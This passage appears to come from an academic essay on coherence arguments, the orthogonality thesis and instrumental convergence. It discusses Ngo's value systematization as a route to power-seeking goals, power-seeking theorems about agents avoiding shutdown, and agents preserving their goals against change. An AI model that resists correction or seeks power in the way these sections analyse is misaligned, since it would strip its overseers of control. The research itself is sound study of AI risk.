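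The benefits of repair may be small. To exploit a cycle, an outsider has to know about it and be able to offer the right trades. Consistent preferences don't protect an AI from other forms of exploitation, such as fraud, threats or the use of better information. An agent can lose money without an exploiter, as the factory system does, but Bales thinks this justifies fixing only the inconsistencies that ordinary events are likely to expose. A cruder fix may be enough for those. For example, the factory system could keep its cycle but change plans at most once a night.

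The repair also has drawbacks. Checking a large set of preferences for consistency takes computation, and a developer might get more from using the same effort to improve the system's forecasts. Bales adds a less obvious drawback, which arises when an AI designs its own successor. Suppose the factory system builds a successor that ranks the plans fast, safe, cheap. This successor will pay to switch from cheap to fast. The factory system prefers cheap to fast, so by its standards the successor is paying to make things worse. Every repair has this drawback, because every repair reverses at least one of the factory system's preferences.

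Bales concludes that coherence pressure may still push AI systems towards behaving approximately like expected-utility maximisers, especially in situations they meet often or where someone is likely to exploit them. Yudkowsky's position is closer to this than it may appear, because he accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He suggests, however, that a powerful AI's remaining mistakes may be too subtle for humans to notice, so it will look coherent to us.

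This weaker claim seems reasonable, although it may not extend to completeness, since Thornley's agent avoids dominated strategies without ranking everything.

### From consistency to goal-directedness

Consistency alone doesn't make an agent pursue a recognisable goal, since Shah's construction gives a utility function to any behaviour, including random twitching. Grace (2021) replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that although coherence makes no behaviour impossible, it could still make some kinds much more likely than others.

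Grace also argues that an agent whose behavior looks consistent can still be internally inconsistent. Suppose an assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. An observer could explain these choices by saying the assistant likes agreeing to salespeople's offers. But if it actually wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change.

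Grace compares two parked cars. The couple in one car are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are stationary, but we expect the second one to move once the couple settle their argument.

Grace describes three ways coherence pressure could work. An agent might reform its own preferences, the people or processes that produce agents might favour consistent ones, or consistent agents might outcompete others. Grace guesses that reform usually makes an agent more goal-directed, for two reasons. First, a reformed agent will probably resemble its earlier self. If it used to trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a desire to ride a dolphin. Second, it will waste less effort working against itself. A company that rotates among three chief executives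 with different strategies achieves less than it would under any one of them.

The factory example supports this. A system that keeps changing plans does little for output, cost or safety, while a system with any of the three repaired rankings can pursue its preferred plan all night. Repairing the ranking therefore makes the system more effective, but since this is true of all three rankings, we can't say what it will be effective at.

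Grace is careful about how strong the pressure is, because humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become consistent and still choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox. In Yudkowsky's version, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with both chances halved, so no utility function fits both preferences.

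AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), also mainly by Grace, lists conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences, the likely loss must be large enough to matter, and the agent must regard the loss as a reason to change. This last condition may not hold. The factory system approved of every switch that led to its $15 loss, so it could conclude either that its preferences are faulty or that the money was well spent.

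### What the argument has to assume

Richard Ngo objected that Grace's reply depends on a distinction between an agent's real preferences and its behaviour, but doesn't explain what the real preferences are. Grace's attempted definition refers to a tendency to act in ways that favour certain outcomes, which is again a fact about behaviour. Shah's problem then returns, because many different preferences fit the same behaviour.

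Ngo compared utility to a video game character's health points, which kill the character when they run out. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but a surgeon would make little progress by trying to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible. Another commenter replied that a theorem showing doctors how to use health points to decide which patients to treat first would be a major advance. Ngo agreed but thought that AI designers are more like the surgeon, because they need to know how goals work inside a mind.

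The objection is serious for a general theory of minds, but less serious when we know how a system works. The factory system counts wins on three measures, and anyone who can read its program can find the conflict without inferring it from its behaviour.

Shah raised a different objection, that Grace had mistaken the view under attack. Shah agrees that if an agent already cares about fairly simple things, we can infer something from coherence arguments about how it will pursue them. Shah had been arguing against an earlier step, the inference from "this system is very intelligent" to "this system cares about something". An expert system that answers questions might be extremely capable without caring about anything, and no theorem about consistent preferences rules this out.

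Grace and Shah then found they largely agreed that coherence pressure can strengthen goals an agent already has in some weak form, but probably has no effect on an agent without any. Neither claimed to know how strong the pressure is between these two cases. The remaining question is where the weak goals come from, and answering it requires looking at how people design and train the system.

### From many narrow values to a few broad ones

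Ngo's *Value systematization* proposes a process that might make the values of AI systems trained by current methods more coherent. In value systematization, an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Ngo compares this to physicists' discovery that Newtonian mechanics is a special case of general relativity. The clearest human example is utilitarianism. Some people start with the usual mixture of moral intuitions and end up caring mainly about total welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions and overrides others.

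In this process, simplicity, which favours one broad value over many narrow ones, competes with *conservatism*, which favours keeping the agent's existing values and goals. Ngo suggests that neural network training encourages both. It changes a network in small steps, which tends to preserve old values, but it is also biased towards simple solutions that apply to new cases.

Ngo's examples show how similar starting points can lead to different results:

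| Starting values | Possible broad value |
|---|---|
| Obedience and human morality | Doing what people would want in some idealised setting |
| Obedience and appearing trustworthy | Getting high reward |
| Human morality and coordinating with other AIs | Benevolence towards other agents |
| Emotional connections with people, or appearing trustworthy | Gaining influence over people |

In the first two rows, obedience leads to one outcome most people would welcome and one that is worrying. Ngo thinks systematisation can be harmless, but considers it the most plausible way for an AI to acquire broad, misaligned goals that give it a reason to seize power. The change is hard to predict from what the system does at first, because its early values would mostly produce acceptable behaviour.

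For the factory system, the broad value could be maximising output, minimising cost or minimising injuries. These are about equally simple, and each preserves two of the three original preferences, so simplicity and conservatism don't determine which one the system adopts. Ngo adds that simplicity depends on the concepts an agent already uses. For a system with a detailed model of the accounts and only a crude model of the workers, minimising cost might be the simplest value.

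Systematisation would make an AI's values broader, but Ngo also describes an opposite process, value concretisation. For example, an AI that values acquiring resources might be trained further in a setting where money is the only resource. The narrower value of acquiring money would earn just as much reward and might be simpler, so the broader one could disappear. Ngo thinks concretisation might even remove a hidden, misaligned goal if that goal rarely affected the system's behaviour. Whether an AI's values become broader or narrower would then depend on its training, and either change could make them simpler.

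### Could coherence make an AI ethical?

The most optimistic claim is that a sufficiently intelligent agent will reason its way to good goals. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, develops a case for this from assumptions that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had used to argue that superintelligent AI would be dangerous. Bostrom's best-known example is an AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Petersen observes that "maximise paperclips" is a surprisingly vague goal. The AI would have to decide whether staples count, whether a 20-nanometre paperclip counts, and whether something is still a paperclip if there is no paper left to clip.

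The argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can specify a complex final goal fully in advance.
2. An AI with such a goal must therefore learn what the goal is.
3. The best way to learn it is to look for coherence among beliefs and possible goals.
4. Coherence requires an agent to act in harmony with its own future goals.
5. For software that can copy itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and any other successor.
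6. The same connection runs backwards, so the AI should also seek coherence with the aims of its predecessors, including the people who designed it.

The designers' aims are in turn entangled with other people's, so the AI would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals. Petersen suggests that doing this is plausibly the same thing as ethical reasoning.

The third premise answers a puzzle from David Hume. If an agent changes its final goal for a reason, the reason seems to come from some deeper goal, which must have been the final one. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the agent hasn't learned anything. Petersen replies that coherence can guide the change without being a goal itself. If a goal both requires and forbids paperclips shorter than 20 nanometres, the agent has to resolve the conflict. But Petersen says it must do this using tiebreakers, and the demand for coherence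 doesn't supply them.

For the fourth premise, Petersen uses Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. To save a little money, she schedules surgery without anaesthetic for a Tuesday. This does look incoherent, because she knows she will be horrified when the day comes and will try to cancel, so she has to plan against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital.

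Petersen himself adds the step back to predecessors, and it goes well beyond what coherence requires. Hortense's plan fails because her later self will undo it. An AI that knows what its designers wanted, and wants something else, has no such conflict in its plans. The designers' wishes matter to it if it wants to carry them out or if the designers can still interfere with it, but having been created by them doesn't make their goals its own.

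The first two premises are claims about how people can build AI, and Petersen admits that they might not hold. A designer could perhaps specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and size exactly, leaving the AI nothing to learn. The premise about copies is a claim about personal identity. Petersen needs these premises because consistency alone doesn't make an agent good. Allan Gibbard had already pointed out that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could aim to maximise suffering. Even the premise about identity might not reform him, since he could accept that there is no sharp line between people and consistently want everyone to suffer, himself included.

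Suppose the factory system accepts the whole argument and tries to reconcile the goals of everyone involved. The production manager ranks the plans by output, the accountant by cost and the night workers by injuries. If the system lets the majority decide between each pair of plans, it ends up with the same cycle it started with. It can avoid the cycle by giving people's goals different weights, but giving all the weight to the accountant is as consistent as giving most of it to the workers. A judgement that injuries matter more than money would support the second choice, but that is the ethical judgement the argument was supposed to establish.

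Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent AI will automatically be ethical at about 30%. Even that estimate depends on more than coherence. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals are independent. Dung explains in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that an opponent of this thesis would need to hold that moral reasoning and knowledge constrain a system's final goals. Unless something connects moral knowledge to motivation, a system could know exactly what morality requires and still have no motive to do it.

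Competition might push AIs' goals in a particular direction without making those goals better. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an AI might change its utility function to bargain, make credible promises or resist blackmail, if other agents can at least partly observe the function. For instance, a supplier has less reason to threaten a factory if it can see that the system running the factory would rather stop production than give in. Miller and colleagues suggest that AIs in highly competitive environments might converge on nearly the same utility function. If so, the other agents and the game they are playing would determine what that function values, and a function that helps an AI win negotiations could be bad for everyone else.

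### What chooses the repair

The direction of a repair can depend on details that seem purely technical. Suppose the factory system would pay up to $60 to switch from the safe plan to the fast one, $6 to switch from fast to cheap, and $15 to switch from cheap back to safe. Someone selling it these switches could collect up to $81 per cycle.

The system could repair the cycle by reversing its weakest preference, cheap over fast, which gives the ranking fast, safe, cheap. It could instead adjust all three prices equally. Consistent differences in value must add up to zero around a cycle, and these add up to $81, so the system subtracts $27 from each, leaving $33, −$12 and −$21. It now values fast $33 above safe, cheap $12 above safe and fast $21 above cheap, so the ranking is fast, cheap, safe.

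Both methods are sensible and end the losses. The first reverses only one preference, while the second changes the prices as little as possible, measured by the sum of squared changes. They start from the same preferences, but the safe plan comes second under one method and last under the other.

The starting preferences matter too. If the system would have paid only $3 for fast over safe, with the other prices unchanged, both methods would put the safe plan first. Developers could lower that price by training the system with a heavier penalty for injuries. They could also program it to ask the night workers before reversing any preference about safety. As Grace notes, how an agent corrects its preferences depends on its design.

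Coherence pressure can therefore change a system's goals, as some people expect. A repaired system gives up at least one of its old preferences and pursues the others more steadily, and it may then resist further changes. A test that offered the factory system only the fast and cheap plans would have shown it choosing the cheap plan every time. After either repair at the original prices, it would choose the fast one. But a ranking with the safe plan on top would have stopped the system from wasting money just as well, and a system that wanted as many injuries as possible would have had the same reason to make its preferences consistent.

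## The view that any goal can be pursued efficiently

The orthogonality thesis generalises the case of the factory system whose goal was injuries. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes", so that in principle "more or less any level of intelligence" can go with "more or less any final goal". One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

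Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. *General purpose intelligence*, a defence of the thesis, suggests "efficiency" as a better word. Such skill is more than admissibility requires, because an agent that predicts badly can still be admissible.

The phrase "more or less" allows for several exceptions. A simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, or the processing power to connect the goal to its decisions. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also notes that a combination can be logically possible without being easy to build.

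David Hume's view that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act supports the thesis. Someone who believes the house is on fire runs outside only because they also want to live. If Hume was right, an agent could acquire any number of true beliefs without acquiring a new final goal. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent could have other desires strong enough to override them, or could be highly intelligent without forming those beliefs. Its design might also be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires.

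### Possible agents and likely agents

Bostrom's thesis is about which agents could exist, but a forecast about AI needs a claim about which agents people will produce. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers on AI risk defend the thesis about possible agents and then reason as if intelligence and goals will have almost no relationship in practice.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* states a strong form of the thesis, in which creating an intelligent agent to pursue a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal itself. In its example, an alien credibly offers a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip. People could work out how to make a great many paperclips without special trouble, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same plans.

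This shows that planning for paperclips isn't especially hard, but not that any training process will produce a system with that goal. Some goals may be more likely than others to result from training, just as the owner's birthday is a more likely code for a four-digit lock than most others, even though all 10,000 codes are possible.

### Replacing the utility function

The coherence theorems support the possibility claim. Suppose a planning program at the factory has a table that forecasts output, cost and injuries under each plan, and a formula that turns these into a utility. It picks the plan with the highest expected utility. Now we change only the formula, so that utility rises with injuries instead of output.

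The theorems still hold, as they did when the controller became a saboteur. The planner's probabilities are still safe from a Dutch book, its preferences still satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and its choices are admissible under the new losses if it gives every state positive probability.

The argument proves that the new goal is formally consistent, but not that a program could achieve it. For example, an agent might want to label every computer program according to whether it eventually stops or runs forever. We can write down a utility function for this goal, but Alan Turing proved that no program can label them all correctly.

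The argument also doesn't show that the new planner would be stable, since it might revise its own formula as it learned. It doesn't show that training could produce such a planner either, because that depends on the training method and the data. If the forecasts didn't cover injuries, someone would have to extend the table before installing the new formula.

### Indifference to future Tuesdays

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who, in advance, always prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day, and has no further reason for this. Hortense, who booked surgery without anaesthetic for a Tuesday, is a later version of this man.

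On any given Monday, a simple loss function can represent his preferences by assigning each unit of pain a loss of 0 on a future Tuesday and 1 on any other day. An agony of 100 units tomorrow then has a loss of 0, while a pinprick of 1 unit on Wednesday has a loss of 1. Ranking lotteries by expected loss violates none of the axioms.

A man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays can still lose money over time. On Monday he would pay a dollar to exchange a pinprick on Wednesday for agony on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he would pay another dollar to change back. He loses money because his preferences change overnight, not because ignoring Tuesdays is strange. A hospital scheduling program that gave no weight to patients' pain on Tuesdays, even when Tuesday came, would book the most painful procedures for Tuesdays every week. This money pump wouldn't work on it because its ranking would never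 change.

Parfit considered the man's preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but notes that the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning, which is all the orthogonality thesis requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* contrasts theories that base a person's reasons on their desires with theories that base them on what is valuable. In value-based theories, the coherent action may not be the one a person has reason to take. The hospital's program could be perfectly coherent even if there is no good reason for it to treat Tuesdays differently.

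### Goals that depend on the agent's reasoning

Some goals are harder to install because they concern the agent's own thinking. In a 2026 debate about orthogonality, one commenter suggested the goal of filling the universe with paperclips while believing that 4 is prime. This goal takes only a few words to state, but the agent would need reliable arithmetic to run its factories and would have to keep one false belief from corrupting the rest of that arithmetic. Replacing an agent's utility function leaves its beliefs unchanged only if the new function doesn't reward particular beliefs. This one rewards a belief that violates the stricter probability axioms, which require certainty in mathematical truths.

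Goals that are merely too hard are less of a problem for this view. An agent that can't label every program correctly can still try to label as many as possible, and people often work towards goals they don't know how to achieve.

A commenter on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* considers the thesis refuted because some goals don't fit into a very simple model of the world. Bostrom's exception for unintelligent systems already allows for this. The fact that a beetle can't want to prove theorems doesn't show that a mathematician can't have a beetle's goals.

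### The obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, formerly of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the "obliqueness thesis" in 2024. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents agree. She rejects both Arbital's strong form of orthogonality and the opposite view that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence grows. On her view, an agent doesn't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values that stay fixed.

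Taylor uses the argument from replacing the utility function against orthogonality. Exact Bayesian reasoning and exact maximisation of expected utility take far too much computation in a complex environment. Only very intelligent agents can approximate them, and avoiding money pumps gives such agents a reason to try. A simple agent has no exact utility function to replace, so anyone who starts the argument with an exact utility function has already assumed an extremely intelligent agent.

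Taylor also uses the fact that moving a factor from an agent's utilities to its probabilities doesn't affect its choices. If thinking changes the agent's beliefs, and we can't separate its beliefs from its values by observing its behaviour, it is unclear what it means for the values alone to have stayed the same.

Taylor also argues that an agent has to express its goal in terms of what it thinks exists, and that learning can change what it thinks exists. Suppose an agent wants every clock in the galaxy to strike noon at the same moment, and then learns about relativity, in which observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. Its goal no longer describes a single outcome. The agent must decide which outcomes would count as success, and its old utility function doesn't determine which.

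These are good reasons to doubt that a goal can pass unchanged through any amount of learning. They are weaker reasons to doubt that strange goals are possible, and Taylor agrees that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible. Highly intelligent agents come close to maximising expected utility, but the formalism still leaves their utility function open, which is Taylor's own reason for denying that goals converge. The agent with the clocks could settle on the time as measured from the Sun or from the centre of the galaxy. It could pursue either of these peculiar goals efficiently.

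Nobody knows how large the effect is. On a scale where 90 degrees means intelligence and values are independent, Taylor guessed 3 degrees and a commenter guessed 60, though Taylor admits it is unclear what the number measures.

### Goals under competition

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post from April 2026, extends Taylor's argument. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist and that intelligence doesn't make an agent kind. But it argues that when agents compete and improve themselves, those whose goals involve becoming more intelligent and keeping their options open have an advantage. A paperclip maximiser must keep the idea of a paperclip meaningful as its understanding of physics improves, go on valuing paperclips after learning that the goal was an accident of training, and resist changes that would make it more adaptable.

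An earlier post, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. AIs that waste nothing on paperclips would eventually displace AIs that waste even a little. Suppose two AIs start at the same size and double whatever resources they reinvest each year. If one of them spends 1% of its resources on paperclips each year, after 500 years it is less than 1% as large as its rival.

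But an AI that wants paperclips doesn't have to make them early. If it reinvests everything for 500 years and only then starts production, it keeps up with its rival and has vastly more material for paperclips. In this example, competition penalises impatience rather than the wish for paperclips. It also penalised impatience among Blume and Easley's traders.

The 2026 post replies that an agent that keeps revising itself may not preserve the distinction between means and ends for that long. This is an empirical claim, and the post lists results that would count against it, such as increasingly capable models keeping their literal training targets while their concepts change.

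Critics in the comments answered that orthogonality was always a claim about what a designer who understood intelligence deeply could build, so competition can favour some goals without contradicting it. One commenter doubted that competition favours great intelligence, since ants are very successful. The commenter added that thinking uses energy, so the winners might be simple, fast-spreading machines that are only as clever as they need to be. The post's author replied that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants can adapt.

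A single AI might also defeat all its rivals early and then prevent new ones from appearing. The post objects that staying in control would take a lot of intelligence. It probably would, but a paperclip maximiser could maintain that intelligence in order to make paperclips.

### Moral knowledge

Moral realists believe there are objective moral facts, and some think that anyone who fully understands these facts will want to act on them. If those realists are right, a sufficiently intelligent agent might acquire good goals whatever goals it started with.

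If someone objects that a system could know what morality requires but have no motive to do it, a realist could reply that the system doesn't really understand morality. Bostrom can accept this, because a system could lack some faculty that full moral understanding may require and still be superb at prediction and planning.

To refute the orthogonality thesis, a realist would have to show that no system can be very good at prediction and planning without also having that faculty. The existence of moral facts doesn't imply this.

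### Different goals, the same means

Bostrom argues that we can predict some of what an unfamiliar agent will do, even if goals can vary widely. His *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some means are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, a machine that counts sand and a machine that calculates digits of pi both need electricity. Bostrom's list of such means includes survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

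Coherence alone doesn't produce these predictions. They also depend on the environment, because an agent has no reason to collect money where money buys nothing. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved theorems about which features of an environment matter. They consider an agent in an environment with finitely many states, each of which gives a reward. The agent always knows which state it is in and follows an optimal policy. Its power in a state is

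(1 − γ)/γ × the average of (the best total reward achievable from that state − the reward of the state itself).

The average is over possible reward functions, and γ is the agent's discount factor. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. The subtraction leaves out a reward the agent can no longer affect.

Suppose a robot can either switch itself off permanently or enter a part of the house with a kitchen and a cellar, where it can move between the rooms or stay in either one. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2. Being in the kitchen has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

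Now suppose the robot cares only about its long-run average reward, and that the off state, the kitchen and the cellar have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Switching off is best in two of the six possible orders, and staying on is best in the other four. Turner and colleagues are counting rearrangements of this kind when they write that "most" reward functions favour an action. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single final state while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open, so most reward functions favour staying alive.

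The theorems require that the futures open to the agent after one action include a copy, with the states relabelled, of those open after another. Turner and colleagues say this symmetry is hard to satisfy when the agent discounts future rewards. When only the long-run average reward matters, a weaker condition is enough, and many environments meet it. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

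Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others. They also acknowledge that designers don't choose rewards at random.

### Counting sheep

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, proposes replacing the environment's off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does something like counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network.

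If Dreamland has ten states, the robot has twelve places to settle, including the kitchen and the cellar. The highest reward is in Dreamland in ten twelfths of the possible arrangements, so most reward functions now send the robot there permanently. If the theorems are a good guide to behaviour, developers could use Dreamland to deal with agents that avoid being switched off. But if a sensible agent would regard ten ways of counting sheep as much the same as being off, the number of states was never a good guide to behaviour. As with Maurice's holidays, the result depends on which outcomes count as different.

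Thorstad also distinguishes between what would help an agent and what it will do. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad also values other people's welfare and the rule of law, and so wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of being caught. Predicting a catastrophe requires showing that an AI would want power strongly enough to outweigh everything else it values. That is a claim about the AI's final goals, which the theorems don't address.

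### Agents with random goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligence with randomly selected desires and asks what it would probably do. In a one-off choice between two acts, the superintelligence is equally likely to prefer either, even if one would bring it resources or keep it alive. But Gallow finds some tendencies in more complicated decisions.

An agent with randomly chosen preferences tends to leave less to chance. The value of an uncertain act is an average over several outcomes, and an average of random numbers is seldom the highest number on a list. The agent also tends to keep its options open. Suppose it is offered ten prizes, one per day, and can take only one. It will take the first only if it prefers that prize to all nine others, which has a probability of 1/10.

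The agent also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it can keep them and then choose between prizes A and B, or change them in a way that guarantees it will choose A. Keeping them lets it choose the better of two outcomes by its present standards, while changing them leaves it with only one. If the values of these three outcomes are independent random numbers, the agent keeps its desires with probability 2/3.

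An agent that favors keeping its options open may still risk its life. Gallow describes an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. If its desires are random, it will often play, because surviving gives it more choices. Gallow finds support for desire preservation but not for most of Bostrom's list of convergent instrumental goals.

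*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, disputes even desire preservation. It argues that an agent that gives up a goal isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. This may be right about what instrumental rationality requires, but an agent that judges every option by its present goals, as Gallow's agent does, will often see giving up a goal as a loss before doing it.

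Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also considers agents with random utility functions, but finds more support for convergence. Tarsney measures power by the range of lotteries over outcomes that an agent can bring about. Suppose a small budget lets an agent raise the probability of any one of three outcomes to 50%, and a large budget lets it raise that probability to 80%, with the rest divided equally between the other two outcomes in each case. The agent will choose the large budget whichever outcome it likes best, unless it is indifferent between all three.

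If the larger set of lotteries contains the smaller one but they share part of their boundary, the agent is only more likely than not to choose the larger. The proof again uses the separating hyperplane theorem, which shows that for any lottery found only in the larger set, some utility function ranks it above everything in the smaller set.

Most real choices make some outcomes easier to reach and others harder. A year of learning surgery, for example, makes different things possible than a year of learning law. Tarsney proves that no measure of power that works for random agents can rank all such options, so we often can't predict anything from convergence without knowing something about the agent's goals. We can predict more when the agent has a good chance of gaining almost absolute power.

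Even where convergence predicts what an agent will do, that behaviour reveals little about its final goal. Suppose an observer thinks a new controller is equally likely to be the careful operator or the saboteur, and offers it a larger budget. Both would accept, so the observer should still give each a probability of 1/2. To tell them apart, the observer has to see a choice where their goals conflict, such as whether to stop the machine when the alarm sounds.

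## What measurements show about coherence, accuracy and goals

The theorems allow a coherent agent to have false beliefs and harmful goals, but we can't use them to work out how often this happens. Among existing people and AI systems, the more coherent ones might still tend to have more accurate beliefs or better goals. Such a tendency would have to come from how people learn or how developers train their models, and we can find out whether it exists only by measuring.

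### Consistent forecasts and accurate forecasts

We can check whether a forecast about 2028 is consistent with the forecaster's other forecasts before we can check whether it is accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether language models that pass such consistency checks are also more accurate. They asked each model logically related questions separately and checked the answers against ten rules of probability. One rule is that the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1. Another is that the probability of A times the probability of B given A must equal the probability of both A and B.

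They measure a violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by making a Dutch book against the forecasts. The trader can't make unlimited money by betting more, because each trade moves the price. Moving an event's probability from p to q earns the trader log(q/p) dollars if the event happens and log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) dollars if it doesn't.

If the controller has credences of 0.6 in both "sound" and "faulty", the trader moves both to 0.5, losing 18 cents on whichever claim is true and gaining 22 cents on the other, for a sure profit of 4 cents. Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 would yield 1 cent, and Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 1 cent or more as a failure. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Credences of 0.89 and 0.01 yield almost 6 cents, although their sum, like that of 0.5 and 0.6, differs from 1 by only 0.1.

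The study tested eight models from 2024 on two sets of questions whose answers had since become known. One set had 242 questions from forecasting websites, and the other had 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. The study measured accuracy by the Brier score, which is the average squared error. The table gives correlations across forecasters. A positive number means that forecasters who did worse on the measure also tended to make less accurate forecasts.

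| Measure | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trader's profit, all ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Trader's profit, rule for "B given A" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Trader's profit, negation rule | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Errors on a general-knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Consistent forecasters were therefore generally more accurate, and the rule for "B given A" predicted accuracy much better than the exam did. The theorems establish only that a coherent forecaster can be wrong, so they are compatible with this correlation. Training a better model usually improves both its knowledge of the world and its reasoning, so accuracy and consistency can rise together even if neither causes the other. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the correlation to this.

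Testing whether consistency itself improves accuracy requires changing the consistency of forecasts and measuring the effect on their accuracy. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asks GPT-4o mini a question and some related ones, treats the forecasts as prices, works out the consistent values to which a trader would move them, and returns the new forecast for the original question. Repeating the procedure made the forecasts more consistent on the rule being applied, but didn't reliably make them more accurate or more consistent on other rules. A clear gain in accuracy would have been good evidence that removing incoherence improves beliefs.

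The accuracy argument for coherence guarantees a gain only for the related forecasts taken together. For example, moving (0.5, 0.6) to (0.45, 0.55) makes the first forecast worse if its event happens. A forecaster can also satisfy the negation rule by answering 50% to everything. That strategy fails the rule for "B given A", since 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5, which may partly explain why that rule is a better guide to accuracy.

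### Economists and prostate cancer

Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, looked for the same connection in people. At the annual meeting of the American Economic Association, they interviewed 133 men, nearly all economists, about the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer.

The interviewer told each man that 5% of men in their fifties without symptoms test positive and 2.5% have the cancer. The man then estimated the chance that a man who tests positive has cancer, and the chance that a man with cancer tests positive. By Bayes's theorem, the first answer must be half the second, because 2.5 is half of 5. Answers of 34% and 68%, which match the published estimates, meet this requirement, but so do answers of 5% and 10%.

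Separate questions measured the accuracy of the men's beliefs about the lifetime risk of a diagnosis, which is about 17.7%, and of dying from the disease, which is about 2.8%. Among the 125 men whose answers allowed a comparison, the correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was −0.04. The 24 whose answers obeyed Bayes's theorem exactly were typically wrong about the risks by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.5 for the others, though this difference could be due to chance. If the true correlation had been as high as 1/3, a sample of this size would have had a 97% chance of detecting it.

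The survey tests consistency on only one pair of answers, and the men had nothing to gain by being right. But it shows how answers can be consistent but inaccurate, since a man can do the arithmetic correctly with figures he has just heard and still have no idea how many people die of the disease.

### What incoherence costs people

Coherent beliefs can do great harm. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig give the example of someone who is 99% sure that HIV doesn't cause AIDS and 1% sure that it does. These credences add up to 100%, so they are coherent. A similar belief in the South African government delayed treatment, which led to an estimated 330,000 deaths. Someone who was 99.9% sure that HIV causes AIDS and 1% sure that it doesn't would be incoherent, but would have started treatment.

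Arkes and colleagues also searched the research literature for evidence that incoherence leaves people worse off. They found 107 articles on money pumps and intransitive choices, but none demonstrated that anyone had repeatedly lost money by trading in a circle. They then asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. Respondents proposed ten studies, and Arkes and colleagues thought only one deserved a closer look. In that study, people placed hypothetical bets that broke a rule of probability.

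The best evidence that incoherence costs people money concerns *preference reversals*. Suppose someone would rather have lottery ticket A than ticket B, but values A at $3 and B at $5. A trader can sell them B for $5, swap it for A, and buy A back for $3, leaving them $2 poorer. Of the 1,036 articles the search found, only four tested whether people lose money this way, and in all four the trading reduced either the reversals or their cost. In one experiment, reversals fell from a third of choices to fewer than 5% after nine rounds.

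So people do become more coherent when they face real losses and can see them. But a person can stop the losses either by choosing B over A or by asking a lower price for B, and the trader has no reason to care which. These experiments would support the stronger claim that coherence constrains goals only if people converged on the better ticket, with "better" defined independently of which ticket they ended up preferring.

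Arkes and colleagues describe a study of more than 800 people in which those who violated expected utility theory and made inconsistent choices over time earned more on average than those who didn't. But they caution that a lack of evidence that incoherence is harmful isn't evidence that it's harmless. Many researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, and those who looked and found none may have had trouble publishing.

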